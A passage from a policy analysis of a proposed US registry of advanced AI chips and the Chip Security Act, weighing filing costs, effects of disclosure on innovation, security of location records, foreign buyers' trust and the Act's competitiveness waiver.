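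If BIS, customs officials and allied governments agreed on the same data fields and format, that could save more than shortening the form. For illustration, typing in the data might cost 1,000 holders a total of $24,000 a year. If a second government wanted the same data in a different format, and each holder spent $50,000 adapting its software, the one-time cost would be $50 million.

### Does a cloud customer count as a holder?

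A registry that listed only chip owners would be cheap, but it would show little about which AI developers use the most computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear in it. Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity the two companies use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon.

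Counting every customer as a holder would be far more expensive. If 100 cloud companies had 500 customers each, and each customer started a new rental every month, the customers would file 600,000 reports a year, compared with 400 if only the cloud companies filed quarterly. The register would also count the same chip twice unless each customer's report referred to the owner's entry.

If a rule requires whoever "operates" a chip to file, that could mean the cloud company that maintains the chip or the developer whose software runs on it. This vagueness could be worse than naming either one, because cautious lawyers would tell both to file and others would tell neither. Researchers have trouble with this distinction too. Epoch AI had to decide how to treat computing power that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, and it says the decision could change its estimates for developers by around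 10 to 25 percent.

A workable compromise would count a cloud customer only if it reserves more than a set number of chips for more than a set time. This would include the largest AI developers but not a start-up that rents eight chips for a weekend. Cloud companies already track reservations to bill their customers, so they could file on their customers' behalf.

### Three existing registers

Registries in other fields can only suggest how a chip registry would fare. Three are useful because they failed in different ways: Canada's registry of long guns (rifles and shotguns), US reporting of beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), and the European Union's reporting scheme for data centres. The Canadian figures below come from the Department of Justice and the Auditor General, the US figures from FinCEN (the Treasury bureau that ran the scheme), and the European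 figures from EU law and the European Commission's first review of the data.

| Register | Registrants | Planned cost | Cost or compliance in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's long-gun registry | About 2 million owners and 7 million guns | C$119 million, with C$117 million to come back in fees | More than C$1 billion by 2004–05, as projected in 2002 |
| US beneficial-ownership reporting | 32.6 million companies expected | About $22.7 billion in the first year, mostly for filers | Roughly 10 million reports by early December 2024 |
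| EU data-centre reporting | Sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | No comparable headline figure | Roughly a third of expected sites in the first round |

Canada's gun registry met the fewest of these conditions. It covered ordinary household property, and people could sell or inherit guns privately. Many owners had never written down a serial number, and some old guns didn't have one. Several provinces refused to administer the programme, which left more of the work to the federal government. Parliament ended long-gun registration in 2012. The billion-dollar figure overstates the cost of the registry itself, because it includes the cost of licensing owners.

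Like Canada's gun registry, a chip registry tracks individual objects by serial number, but the owners and the objects are very different. The Canadian programme cost about C$140 per gun, or around US$100. That is a large addition to the price of a hunting rifle but about 0.3 percent of the price of a $35,000 AI chip. Even a chip registry run as badly as Canada's would be a small expense per chip, provided it excluded consumer hardware.

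The American scheme met several of the conditions. Companies generally knew who their owners were, they could use one free online form, and after the first report they had to file again only when something changed. FinCEN expected a company with a simple structure to spend about $85 on its first report. The total cost was still very large because tens of millions of companies, most of them small, had to report. The scheme exempted many large companies, whereas a chip registry would apply mainly to large ones. The definition of an owner also included anyone with "substantial control", a phrase that was hard for lawyers to interpret, as "operates" would be in a chip registry.

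The compliance figure needs some care because older companies still had until 1 January 2025 to file when a Texas court halted the rule in early December. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. The scheme legally resembles a chip registry in requiring information without limiting what anyone could own, but its costs are a poor guide to a chip registry's costs. At the average of about $700 implied by FinCEN's estimate, 1,000 chip holders would spend $700,000 in total.

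The European scheme's filers most closely match those of a chip registry, since data-centre operators would also be the main holders of registered chips. Its threshold is equivalent to no more than about 500 AI chips at 1,000 watts each, so it excludes households. But it requires yearly figures on energy, water, waste heat and data traffic, some of which operators had not collected before. Colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other people's servers, may not know what those servers do. Germany also set its own reporting threshold at 300 kilowatts, so some operators there have to report under national rules but not European ones.

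A chip registry could ask for simpler facts than the European scheme did, and should get more answers. But the European results show that officials can't assume a small group of professional operators will file just because the law requires it. The operators that ignored the first deadline spent nothing on reporting, so the scheme looked cheaper than it would have been with full compliance. Officials who want a complete chip register would need to budget for finding the holders who don't file.

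## Can reporting alone slow innovation?

A reporting duty can by itself reduce innovation, because it can make a legal project unprofitable. Cheng, writing for Convergence Analysis, argues that a registry that forbids nothing cannot have this effect, but that would be true only if companies chose projects solely by whether they were legal.

Suppose a project would earn R and cost C. Reporting adds a filing cost, F, and lets rivals take away D of the earnings. The company goes ahead if

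R − D > C + F

Without the registry, a project is worth starting if its expected revenue, R, exceeds its cost, C. The registry stops projects whose expected profit, R − C, is smaller than D + F, where D is the earnings lost to rivals who read the register and F is the cost of the paperwork. A project with an expected profit of $10 million would still be worth starting with $20,000 of paperwork, but not if rivals could use the register to take $11 million of its earnings.

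A registry could change these numbers by taking up staff time, showing rivals a company's chip holdings and plans, giving companies a reason to stay below the threshold, or burdening small entrants with costs that large companies barely notice.

### Staff time

Filing costs are small for most holders, so the hours spent on reports matter mainly when they come from people who would otherwise do research. A holder that files four reports a year at 40 hours each spends 160 hours on them, or 8 percent of one person's working year. A large cloud company would give the job to its compliance department, but a university laboratory with one engineer would lose four weeks of that engineer's time.

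In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed national registers of advanced AI models rather than chips. They warned that frequent or overly detailed reports would take resources from research and development. To limit this, they proposed asking only for information that serves a stated purpose and having developers check their entries twice a year. They did not estimate how much research heavier reporting requirements would displace.

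Delaying the use of chips could cost far more than the paperwork of registering them. One proposal would make developers register a model before releasing it. If a chip registry worked the same way, holders couldn't use new chips until they had a registration number. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $35,000 each costs $3.5 billion, so over four years of use, each idle week would waste about $17 million. A rule that required this wait would also no longer be reporting-only. A registry can avoid the delay by letting holders use their chips immediately and giving them, say, 30 days to file.

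### What rivals could learn

A register of holders shows how much computing power each company has, and rivals can infer something about its plans from recent deliveries. If a small developer receives 5,000 chips, a competitor may guess that a larger model is coming and release its own sooner. There appears to be no study of how much this knowledge is worth to a rival AI company.

The closest evidence comes from *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019), which studied European Union rules that make limited-liability companies publish their financial statements. Within EU limits, each country can exempt smaller private companies, which then typically publish only an abridged balance sheet. Because exempt companies must still prepare full accounts for their own use, the study largely separates the effect of publishing information from the cost of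 compiling it.

A limit of 50 employees catches more companies in an industry that needs many workers than in one that needs mostly machines. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke used such differences to compare industries within each country. They also compared the same industry across countries with different limits. Companies may grow or shrink for reasons that affect innovation, which would distort these comparisons. To avoid that distortion, the researchers applied each country's limits to a single Europe-wide distribution of company sizes for each industry and calculated the share of companies that would have to report in full.

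They matched that share to the EU's Community Innovation Survey for up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. The survey counts a product or process as an innovation if it is new or significantly improved for the company itself, so most of the innovations it records are modest. The answers are confidential, so companies have little reason to leave out work they want to keep from competitors.

When the share of companies that had to report rose by 10 percentage points, the share of innovating companies fell by 1.8 points, from an average of 38 percent. Innovation spending by the average company fell by 16 percent, but total spending in the industry did not fall. Both can be true because the average is calculated from logarithms, so a 50 percent cut by a small company lowers it about as much as a 50 percent cut by a large one. The average can therefore fall when many small companies cut back,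 even if a few big spenders keep the total from falling.

Breuer and colleagues also separated the losses of disclosing companies from the gains of others. Using data on which industries buy from and sell to each other, they measured how much a company's competitors, suppliers and customers had to publish. With those companies' reporting held constant, the same 10-point rise cut the share of innovating companies by 2.3 points rather than 1.8. More reporting by the related companies raised the share. Disclosure thus moved some of the rewards of innovation from the companies that published to their competitors, suppliers and customers.

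A study of a German reform, using a different design, supports this result. Until 2007, only 5 to 10 percent of German limited-liability companies obeyed the publication rule. Compliance rose above 90 percent after the government introduced a central register and escalating fines. Breuer and colleagues compared local markets that had many limited-liability companies with markets that had few, using a sample of more than 20,000 companies from 2002 to 2013. Where the reform applied to more companies, fewer of them innovated, and total local spending on innovation fell. The declines were greatest in markets with only one or two companies, where companies had kept their profits secret and had no neighbours' accounts to learn from. The reform coincided with the financial crisis, but the researchers tested whether tighter credit explained the declines and concluded that it did not.

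These percentages can't be applied directly to AI chips. They measure what happens when another tenth of an industry publishes its accounts, which reveal profit margins and research activity that a chip register would leave out. But accounts can be a year old when published. A public register with quarterly filings and six months of plans, like the filings BIS proposed in 2024, would give rivals fresher information. The percentages therefore suggest only the likely direction of the effects, not their size. Publishing chip holdings would probably hurt small, specialised developers most, and might hardly change total spending on AI research.

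### Would a confidential registry have the same effect?

A confidential registry reverses the European comparison, because companies compile the information but their rivals never see it. D should then be close to zero, leaving only the filing cost.

A US programme offers a rare test of this because its data were confidential at first and public later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made thousands of industrial sites measure their greenhouse gas emissions from 2010 and report them each year, without limiting what they could emit. It published the first figures in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American sites with Canadian ones, most of which shared the same markets and energy prices but had been under a public reporting rule for longer. After publication, emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9 percent relative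 to the Canadian ones. Tomar found no significant response while the sites were measuring their emissions and reporting them only to the EPA.

The finding about the confidential period is the weaker of the two. No official emissions figures existed for most sites before 2010, so Tomar estimated them for 2008 and 2009 and may have missed a small response. Emissions are also a different outcome from innovation. Still, the pattern fits the idea that companies change their behaviour mainly when outsiders can see the numbers.

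Tomar found that after publication, investment by American companies rose by 2.5 percent of their assets relative to Canadian companies, while gross margins showed no significant change. Sites used their peers' figures to judge their own performance, and the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31 percent. Polluters want to report lower emissions than their peers, but an AI developer that sees a rival's larger cluster may want to buy more chips. McKernon and colleagues list this kind of racing among the risks of sharing data about AI models.

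The risk of a leak brings back some of the loss that confidentiality removes. Suppose a public register would cost a developer $1 million a year in lost advantage, and the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year of a leak that does the same damage. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. A developer that distrusts the government's security will assume a higher chance, and may change its plans even if no leak happens.

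Commercial information loses its value quickly. A competitor would learn little about 2027 from a list of chip holdings from 2024, for example. The address of a data centre, however, stays useful for as long as the building stands.

### The security cost of a list of locations

A file of data-centre locations could help someone sabotage the sites or spy on them. McKernon and colleagues raised both dangers, and added that knowing the type and number of chips could help attackers plan a cyberattack on a particular site. They advised against collecting detailed hardware information in a model registry, because they saw no clear, immediate benefit to policymakers that would justify the risk. Cheng, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed a chip registry five months earlier.

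The two positions are compatible because the registries have different purposes. Officials need some idea of where an exported chip should be to detect diversion, but they don't need to know where a model's chips are to learn what it can do. Even for a model registry, McKernon and colleagues would ask developers for their clusters' total computing capacity and the name of any cloud provider. They also suggested, less firmly, asking for the number and type of chips.

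A stolen register would tell attackers more about some sites than others. A building with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and Sastry and colleagues list heavy electricity use as one reason large-scale AI work is easy to detect. The register would reveal more about smaller sites, and about which customer's chips are in a shared building. If a leak led the operators of 500 sites to spend an extra $1 million a year each on guards and barriers, the total would be $500 million a year, more than twice the $214 million threshold in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act. The number of sites and the spending are assumptions, but they illustrate how a security failure could cost more than the filings.

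Governments have a mixed record of protecting such files. McKernon and colleagues cite a 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management that affected 22.1 million records. Their precedent for secure storage is a federal programme that collected security information from high-risk chemical plants. But an intruder had broken into that programme's online system in January 2024, according to the *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that ran the system.

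The chemical system held plant addresses, quantities of dangerous chemicals, and plans that could include the positions of alarms and fences. The intruder installed a tool on a remote-access device and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond the device. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys where that kind of access could not reach them. It still had to take the system offline, notify the plants, and offer identity protection to people whose names the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. The case supports designing a chip registry on the assumption that someone will eventually get in.

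The best protection is to leave out what officials don't need. A registry for economic planning could record a region instead of a street address, and one for detecting diversion could ask for exact addresses only for exported chips. No chip registry needs floor plans or descriptions of alarms. Officials could also keep addresses and owners' names in separate databases, so that a thief would need both. For a registry of models, McKernon and colleagues would limit access to approved government staff and let the public check only whether a developer had registered a model. A similar check for chips could reveal a purchase, so letting buyers check a serial number would be safer than allowing searches by company name.

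### Staying below the threshold

A threshold spares small holders from filing, but it also gives companies just above it a reason to get below it. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found this under the same American greenhouse gas programme. They studied power plants, which Tomar had left out, and compared changes at plants above and below the reporting threshold of 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year.

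Reporting plants cut their emission rates by 7 percent, but some companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants shifted emissions towards the exempt ones. Emissions rose by at least 25 percent at some small exempt plants, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of the study. The percentages make the shift look larger than it was. A quarter of an exempt plant's emissions is at most 6,250 tons, while 7 percent of a million-ton plant's emissions is 70,000 tons. Yang and colleagues nonetheless took the shifting as evidence that reporting was costly to the companies, since they would not otherwise have rearranged production to avoid it.

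Some companies also stay small to avoid reporting. Breuer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bernard and co-authors in which companies accepted real costs to stay below the size at which a reporting mandate applied. Whether chip holders would do the same is unknown, because the 2024 BIS proposal never took effect, so there is no data on companies near its threshold.

Paperwork alone would give a company little reason to stay below the registration threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 chips and a company with 900 wants 200 more. The new chips would cost about $7 million, while four reports a year, each taking 40 hours at $120 an hour, would cost $19,200. A company that gave up the purchase would presumably be protecting a secret or expecting stricter rules later. Yang and colleagues identify pressure from the public and shareholders as the main reason that power companies responded,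 and a confidential registry would create much less of that pressure.

Splitting a cluster is more plausible than giving up chips. The BIS proposal counted the chips in each cluster, so a company could have stayed under the threshold by building two clusters of 60,000 chips instead of one of 120,000. If the split made training slower, the rule would have reduced research output without reducing the number of chips. Counting all the chips that a company and its affiliates hold, wherever they are, would remove the incentive to split. The greenhouse gas programme counted each plant separately, so companies could gain by moving production. A company could still rent chips instead of buying them, but that would have less effect on how much research takes place than on who has to file.

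### The burden on small entrants

A fixed cost is highest per chip for the smallest holder. If learning the rules and setting up a filing system costs $20,000, a start-up with eight chips pays $2,500 per chip, or about 7 percent of the price of a $35,000 chip. A holder with 1,000 chips pays $20 per chip, and one with 100,000 pays 20 cents.

The European accounts study supports this. The negative effects were strongest among companies with fewer than 50 employees and weaker, or even positive, among those with 250 or more. Breuer and colleagues could not tell whether small companies are inherently more vulnerable to disclosure, because the largest companies had to publish under every country's rules. Changing the reporting thresholds could only give those companies new information about others. A chip registry with a high threshold would instead require large holders to report and exempt small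 ones. If the registry were public, start-ups might learn more from the large companies than they gave away.

Compliance work can also hurt small companies even when nobody gains new information. Breuer and colleagues cite work by Allen and co-authors (2022) suggesting that the costs of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounts, reduced innovation at smaller companies. That law requires far more than a list of serial numbers, so its effect is probably an upper limit on the effect of a chip registry.

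An exemption for small holders would remove most of this burden, and start-ups that rent their computing power would often have nothing to file. The harder case is a young company that grows past the threshold in the middle of an expensive project. A year's grace before its first report would help and would weaken its reason to stay just below the threshold.

### What better data could be worth

A registry could also help innovation by giving planners and researchers information they now have to estimate, such as how much electricity new chips will need. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts before cooling. Utilities already meter the chips that are running, so records of past deliveries would add little, but reports of planned installations would be more useful. If a developer asks three utilities about connecting the same future data centre, a registry could show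 that it has ordered chips for only one site, and the other two utilities could avoid building for demand that never comes.

Official figures could also improve decisions about public computing. Sastry and colleagues point out that governments already pay for computing power for users outside the big technology companies. A government that knew the number and age of its universities' chips could better judge how many to buy. But a survey of universities could provide the same facts, so this benefit alone would hardly justify a national registry. Nobody appears to have put a monetary value on either use.

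Lenders might gain as well. Breuer and colleagues found that mandatory accounts made it easier for companies to get finance, though not by enough to offset the harm to innovation. A neocloud that borrows against its chips could ask the registry to certify that it owns them and has not reported selling them. That might lower its interest rate without revealing anything to competitors.

These benefits last only as long as the registry does. In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would seek to end its greenhouse gas reporting programme, according to EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026). Utilities that had planned around a chip registry could likewise lose it after a change of government.

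Planners mostly need totals, so officials could publish regional figures and keep each company's entry confidential. This works poorly where a few companies own most of the chips. If two companies hold nearly all the chips in a region, each can subtract its own holdings from the published total to estimate the other's. Officials would have to combine that region's figures with its neighbours' or delay publication until the figures were less sensitive. The figures would then be least useful to a grid operator planning for those two companies.

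## Would foreign customers turn to other suppliers?

A registry can reduce American chip designers' foreign sales even if it never blocks a sale. A data-centre company in Frankfurt or Jakarta may dislike the US government knowing what it owns. It may also fear that the checking software gives outsiders a way into its machines, or that the government will one day use the list to cut it off. A company that worries enough will look for chips that the registry doesn't cover.

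Lost sales could easily cost more than the paperwork. At $35,000 each, including related equipment, the 7 million Nvidia chips projected for 2025 would be worth $245 billion. Assuming foreign companies bought a fifth of them, losing 1 percent of those sales would cost about $490 million a year, more than twice the $214 million threshold in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act.

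Whether a buyer leaves also depends on the price of leaving. Let p be the chance that the US cuts the buyer off, K the loss if that happens, and A the extra cost of getting the same computing power elsewhere. Leaving aside other worries, the buyer switches if

p × K > A

For a $35 million cluster, an alternative that costs 20 percent more adds $7 million. If a cut-off would wipe out the cluster's whole value, the buyer switches once the probability of a cut-off passes 20 percent. Chips usually keep working after a supplier stops selling, so the loss would often be smaller and the buyer would accept a higher risk before switching. Export controls already create some of this risk. With a 20 percent threshold, the registry would cause a buyer to switch if it raised their estimate of the probability from 18 to 22 percent, but not if it raised it from 5 to 10 percent.

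### The industry's case

In August 2025, Nvidia wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Transformer pointed out that location checks need neither, but suggested that Nvidia saw the checks and these features as one commercial problem, since overseas customers' distrust of either could reduce its market share.

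In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible." Its president, John Neuffer, also warned that rushing the mechanisms into law could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). CCIA and other industry associations had earlier asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, before requiring anything.

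The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the trust argument most fully in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, its analysis of the 2025 bill. CSIS estimated that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. It reported that chipmakers worried less about such technical costs than about foreign customers coming to see their products as tools of American regulation. Suppliers elsewhere could then present themselves as neutral.

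CSIS cites the F-35 fighter jet as an example. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or walked back purchases, partly over American control through the aircraft's software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a part, so the case doesn't show how much distrust alone mattered. A fighter's buyer also depends on the maker for parts and updates for decades, while an AI developer may replace its chips after four or five years.

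Foreign customers' reactions may depend heavily on whether the vendor or the US government is behind the location checks. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would create an impression of US control over American AI technology. On this view, a mandate could deter customers even though the same software could be a selling point if a vendor offered it.

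### The replies

Supporters of the Act answer that it does not require the functions buyers fear. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from a group that backs the bill, goes further and describes the text as explicitly forbidding them. The version that Huizenga offered in June 2026 is weaker than that. Nothing in it may be read as *directing* the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, or geofencing that hinders a chip's operation. It also leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers untouched. A cautious foreign buyer would notice that this does not ban the Secretary from requiring those functions.

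The Center for AI Safety also argues that chip operators already track each GPU's power use and temperature, using monitoring tools that Nvidia promotes to its customers. Power patterns can reveal when a developer is training a model, which is more sensitive information than the rough region a chip is in. This is a good answer to the worry about how much data a location check would collect.

The group's argument is a weaker answer to the worry about who receives the data. The group stresses that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under a registry, the government would hold the records whether or not anything was wrong. The June text would also let Commerce keep its own record of exported chips, so that reassurance may not hold even for the Act.

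Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security. This supports the claim that tracking is practical. But it is little evidence that foreign buyers would trust such tracking, because Google was tracking its own chips in its own data centres.

The evidence on feasibility now weighs against the industry association. In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, who also plans a bill to license the operation of advanced chips, gave MIT Technology Review his account of Nvidia's private assurances. According to Newsroom America's report of the interview, Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Neither statement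 addresses the second half of the industry's objection, that even a working feature could put customers off.

Nvidia has since taken that commercial risk by making its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the US. In the same announcement, it said it trusted Congress to set limits on exports to countries of concern. Stanciuc noted that Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time, with its chief executive about to testify to Congress. Still, if Nvidia had expected the tool to drive away many customers, it would have had good reason to offer something else.

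One reseller's reaction suggests that buyers may care more about licences than about tracking. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. He objected to the new US licence rule, saying it adds a layer of compliance for customers who have already passed screening and risks "vilifying an entire region". This is one American company's view, and its customers may feel differently.

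Researchers could in principle test the trust argument by comparing orders from the affected cloud companies before and after Nvidia's new condition takes effect. But the condition and the US licence rule arrived in the same month, and both affect cloud companies in Malaysia and the four other countries that the rule added. If orders there fell, researchers could not tell which of the two was the cause. Orders from European cloud companies, outside those five countries, would be more informative.

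### China's questions to Nvidia

China's government has raised the fear of tracking more openly than any other. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial days later, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

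Sales of the H20 did collapse that year, but mostly before the summons. Nvidia's quarterly accounts show the following:

| Quarter ending | H20 sales | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | The US restricted H20 exports in April |
| 27 July 2025 | None to customers in China | The US announced in July that it would allow sales again |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million | China summoned Nvidia on 31 July |

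US export controls caused the fall to zero, since that quarter ended four days before the regulator issued its summons. The summons could only have hurt the recovery, which was minimal. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Press reports from August 2025 also described Chinese officials urging local companies to avoid the H20, and a company that complied might have had no security concerns of its own.

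The next episode suggests that purchasing policy had the larger influence. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would permit sales of the H200, a far more powerful Nvidia chip, according to Lawfare. Nvidia publicised Fleet Intelligence in the same month. In January 2026 Beijing nevertheless cleared three of China's largest technology companies to buy the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, as it tried to balance its need for AI chips against support for domestic producers. Officials probably would not have approved a better chip from the same company six months later if fear of tracking had been decisive in the summer.

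The security concern may still have been sincere, and Transformer judged that the US tracking bill appeared to have fuelled it. But China is the main target of the export controls and wants its own chip industry, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a buyer in Germany or India would react to a registry.

### The 2013 surveillance disclosures

A better-documented scare about American technology began in June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed the agency collecting data from American internet companies. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, soon forecast that US cloud companies would lose $21.5–35 billion over three years. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the damage to the wider industry could reach $180 billion by 2016.

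Some foreign customers left US suppliers after the 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. The German government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014. Cisco, which sells network equipment, reported that its orders from China had fallen 18 percent in the quarter to October 2013. Its orders also fell in several other emerging markets where economies were slowing, so the disclosures explain only part of the drop.

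The overall loss seems to have been much smaller than forecast. In 2015 Forrester put the lost cloud revenue at roughly $500 million for 2014–2016, and found that many customers had taken charge of their own encryption instead of leaving. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have risen faster without Snowden's leaks, and Forrester's figure can only be an estimate, because nobody can observe the contracts that companies would otherwise have won. But the low end of Castro's forecast was nearly as large as all of Amazon's cloud revenue for 2014–2016, and a loss that large should have been visible.

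Microsoft's response shows that customers may voice worries but not pay for a service that addresses them. In 2015 it announced a German cloud service in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary would control access to customers' data, putting it beyond Microsoft's reach. In 2018 it stopped accepting new customers for the service and turned to ordinary data centres in Germany.

Applying this evidence to AI chips is an inference. The 2013 programmes were secret and collected people's communications, while a registry would be set out in public law and would record hardware, so the reaction should be milder. But cloud customers could respond to the programmes by encrypting their data, and chip holders could not avoid registration that way, which could make the reaction stronger. The closest equivalent to encryption would be a register run by the holder's own government that shared only limited information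 with Washington.

### Why allies might object

The dispute would be more intense if the US required foreign companies to report sales to one another. Cheng's 2024 proposal would do this by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Under that rule, US export controls can cover a foreign-made item even if it never passes through the United States. They can apply if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if a plant made it with essential equipment produced from such technology.

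Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, and most designers use American software, so the rule can apply very broadly. It might cover a chip designed in France and manufactured in Taiwan. Each version of the rule specifies which products, destinations or users it covers, so Commerce would have to write a new one for chip reporting. A French cloud company that sold 200 used chips to a German one might then have to tell BIS who bought them and where they went.

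Allied governments would have several reasons to resist. The report could contain commercial information that a European company would not want held in the same country as its largest competitors. It could also conflict with local rules on privacy or on keeping data within national borders. The June text addresses this conflict for the Chip Security Act by requiring Commerce to clarify how its rules apply in countries with such laws and to allow for "novel or flexible approaches". Allied governments could also object to the lack of reciprocity, since American officials would be unlikely to let a foreign government compile a list of the chips in Virginia's data centres on the grounds that the machines that made them contain Dutch parts.

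Allied governments have resisted American export controls on their companies before. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended export controls to equipment that European companies were making with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered companies to fulfil their contracts, and the administration lifted the controls within five months. Those controls banned sales, so a reporting requirement should provoke less anger. But under Cheng's proposal a company that refused to report could lose access to American supply chains, and its government might object more to that penalty than to the reporting requirement.

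Allies could avoid most of this by keeping their own registers in a common format. French companies would report to a French agency, which could tell BIS about a suspicious transfer without handing over the whole list. BIS would then depend on other governments to check the records properly. It could also no longer track chips in any country that did not take part.

### What else could they buy?

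A buyer who distrusts a US registry can't avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD, Google or Amazon, because they are also American. Huawei is the only non-American company among the five largest designers in Epoch AI's shipment estimates. CSIS suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from appearing less politically constrained, but none of them supplies large-scale AI chips in comparable numbers. A registry based on the Foreign Direct Product Rule could also cover these companies' chips if they rely on American tools or software.

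Huawei could not serve many extra customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for only about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. If one in ten purchases of other companies' chips had moved to Huawei, it would have needed to more than double its output, and Chinese companies already wanted its chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output would equal about 5 percent of Nvidia's that year, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

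Chinese supply could grow faster than that forecast. In 2025, Transformer cited reports of an effort to triple China's AI chip production the following year, and noted the rise of Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. But the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so tripling China's output would increase its share only slightly.

Switching to Huawei also brings legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could breach US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or produced them with American technology without permission. A buyer who moved to Ascend chips to avoid an American registry could therefore face more serious legal trouble with the US. Many developers would also need to adapt programs they have written for Nvidia's chips.

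In the earlier inequality, A is large for most buyers today, so few would leave over a reporting duty alone. Smaller changes are more likely. A wary company could rent chips, if the registry listed only owners, or buy second-hand chips that predate the registry. It could also place a modest share of its next order with another supplier as insurance. A government could do more damage by funding a domestic chip designer, but such a programme would take years to affect sales, and many governments already want one for other reasons.

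Supporters of the Act repeat the argument in its early draft that better tracking could increase American sales. The Center for AI Safety adds that officials who can't track chips must either restrict exports to risky regions, which pushes buyers towards other suppliers, or tolerate smuggling. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that a group of companies that track international shipments of sensitive goods also backs the bill. Such companies could gain business from it, however. The June text would require Commerce to send Congress any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but would not require it to relax any rules. A buyer would therefore accept the tracking first and might get easier access later.

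### The competitiveness assessment and the waiver

The June text has a safeguard in case foreign suppliers do catch up. Each year the Commerce Secretary would have to assess how competitive foreign AI chips are against American ones. The Secretary could then waive any of the Act's requirements, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, on finding that:

- the chip security mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness;
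- they are inconsistent with US national security interests;
- Commerce's existing export-control powers have not dealt adequately with the problems that arise from a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the Act.

The text joins these conditions with "and", so lost sales alone would not be enough. The Secretary would also have to notify Congress at least 30 days in advance and supply a detailed quantitative analysis.

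The waiver is slow to help with lost trust because it depends on a large supply of foreign chips already being on the market. By then, American vendors may have lost customers who are expensive to win back. The annual assessment also compares products, so it could miss sales lost because buyers don't want to be on a list, even when the American chip is faster and cheaper. Commerce could catch these losses earlier by asking vendors each year which foreign orders they had lost and what reasons the buyers gave.

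Commerce may soon need such figures. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI. An assessment made before the security mechanisms become compulsory could compare foreign and American chips and give later assessments a baseline.

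## Who gains and who loses if a registry improves enforcement of existing export controls?

A reporting-only registry can cut off a buyer's supply of chips by helping officials enforce export controls, which already ban many shipments to China. If the records show that chips sold to a Malaysian company are no longer in its data centre, officials can investigate and stop the next sale. A Chinese buyer supplied this way then loses its source of chips, the middlemen lose their margin and the American vendor loses an order. Resellers that follow the rules may gain customers, and so may Chinese chip designers.

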